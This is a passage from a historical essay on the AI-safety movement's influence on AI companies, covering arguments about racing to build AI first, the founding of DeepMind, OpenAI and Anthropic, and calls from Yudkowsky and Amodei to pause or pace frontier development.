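| 1 year | 55 million | 0.9 percentage points | 0.0000001 points |
| 10 years | 550 million | 9 points | 0.000001 points |
| 30 years | 1.6 billion | 27 points | 0.000003 points |

Bostrom noted that a utilitarian who cares only about existing people has reason to want both speed and safety, since people have to live long enough to benefit.

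Bostrom's figures imply that the deaths during a delay matter very little, but they don't show whether delay makes extinction less likely. In 2000 Yudkowsky believed that waiting would expose everyone to nanowar. If he had been right that hurrying lowered the total risk, Bostrom's figures would have given him an enormous reason to hurry. Bostrom still wanted superintelligence soon, because he expected it to reduce other risks.

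### Getting there first

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for Goertzel at Webmind, objected to Yudkowsky's new plan in a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky's account of stopping. Legg wrote that solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI. He concluded that a small group that insisted on solving Friendliness beforehand was unlikely to build that AI first, and so was unlikely to affect the future. He also thought that people who worked on Friendliness without a definite AI design would miss important things.

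Yudkowsky answered that research on Friendliness was AI research, because Friendliness ruled out most ways of building an AI and programmers could not add it as a separate part. Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, told Legg that there was no point in being first to build an AI that would turn out badly. Nesov was right if every hurried AI is equally fatal, but if some are safer than others, it can matter a lot who builds the first.

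Carl Shulman, who later worked on the Institute's 2010 summary, accepted that a team might sometimes be right to cut its precautions because a rival was even more reckless, but he warned that people would use this argument in a biased way. Suppose a careful team has a 25 per cent chance of finishing first, and its AI has a 20 per cent risk of disaster. If the team hurries, both figures double, to 50 and 40 per cent.

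| Risk from a rival's AI | Total risk if the team is careful | Total risk if it hurries | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65% | 60% | Hurry |
| 60% | 50% | 50% | Equal |
| 50% | 42.5% | 45% | Be careful |

A team that thinks its rivals' AI has an 80 per cent risk will hurry, even if the true figure is 50 per cent and hurrying makes everyone less safe. The rivals may also respond by cutting precautions. If that raises their risk from 80 to 90 per cent, the total risk after hurrying is 65 per cent and the team has gained nothing.

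In 2010 Legg founded the AI company DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. In 2015 Sam Altman, who was thinking about starting a rival, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so someone other than Google, which had bought DeepMind, should do it first. They went on to found OpenAI, and the email later became public in Musk's lawsuit against the company. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, calls its strategy a calculated bet. It argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders.

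This is close to Yudkowsky's position in 2001, with other AI companies in place of nanotechnology. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and promised to stop competing and help if a safety-conscious project came close to succeeding first. But a company has to judge whether a rival is careful enough to deserve its help, and it has a strong incentive to believe that it is the more careful of the two.

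### What the companies owe to the early movement

Several critics have traced the AI companies to the movements of the 1990s. Adam Becker, a science journalist, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that ideas about the Singularity and the colonisation of space gave technology billionaires' ambitions a moral purpose. In "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to a family of movements that includes transhumanism, extropianism and singularitarianism.

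There is good evidence for the personal links. Cade Metz describes in *Genius Makers* (2021) how DeepMind's founders used the Institute's 2010 Singularity Summit to reach the investor Peter Thiel, who also donated to the Institute. Thiel became one of their first backers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, became worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky's essays. He invested in DeepMind and later led Anthropic's first large funding round.

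In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in the subject, helping DeepMind get funded, and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing a critic, so his ranking deserves some doubt, but his account of OpenAI's founding carries more weight because he took part in that decision.

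It is harder to show that the technology depended on the movement. The methods behind modern AI came largely from university researchers with no connection to the extropians, and Google was investing heavily in AI before it bought DeepMind. Someone would probably have built large AI systems anyway. The movement supplied some founders, some early money, and an argument that let people who feared AI feel justified in building it. That may have brought powerful AI forward by some years, although nobody can measure how many.

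Its warnings had effects too. The same companies employed researchers to study the risks, and many of those researchers had learned about the problem from Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

### Calls to stop and to slow down

In 2000 Yudkowsky asked Leitl whether he would really bomb people who had worked hard on Friendliness. In 2023 Yudkowsky himself wanted states to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was writing in *Time* magazine, where he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He also wanted states to limit the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and to lower that limit as methods improved. An open letter that March had asked AI companies to pause their largest training projects for six months, but Yudkowsky did not sign it because he thought it asked for too little.

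He would have liked to allow AI for biology if it was not trained on text from the Internet. In an interview that year, he said that a pause of a few years would not be enough to solve the problem, and that he hoped people could use the time to make humans more intelligent. Den Otter had the same order of priorities in 1999, though he mainly wanted to enhance himself.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a New York Times best seller according to *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a copy of his Wikipedia article. They argue in part that companies grow their AIs through training rather than design them, so nobody knows how to give an AI the goals its makers intend. If that is right, a careful company can't solve the problem by working a little longer than its rivals.

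The title expresses more certainty than Yudkowsky's record justifies. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career, and the dates he predicted for nanotechnology are a good example. But people can want a delay without being certain of disaster.

By September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI company Anthropic, was also asking for a slower pace. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of advances across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development.

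Amodei was not asking for the halt that Yudkowsky wanted, and Anthropic continued to build more powerful models. The company committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators may find dangers that a company has missed, but having them doesn't by itself give anyone more time to fix those dangers.

In 2001 Yudkowsky thought a team could pause its AI only briefly, because a longer pause would let a careless rival overtake it. If all the leading companies paused together, they would have more time for safety work, because none would have to finish before another overtook it. The pause could last until a rival outside the agreement caught up, which could take years if the agreement included everyone able to afford the computers.
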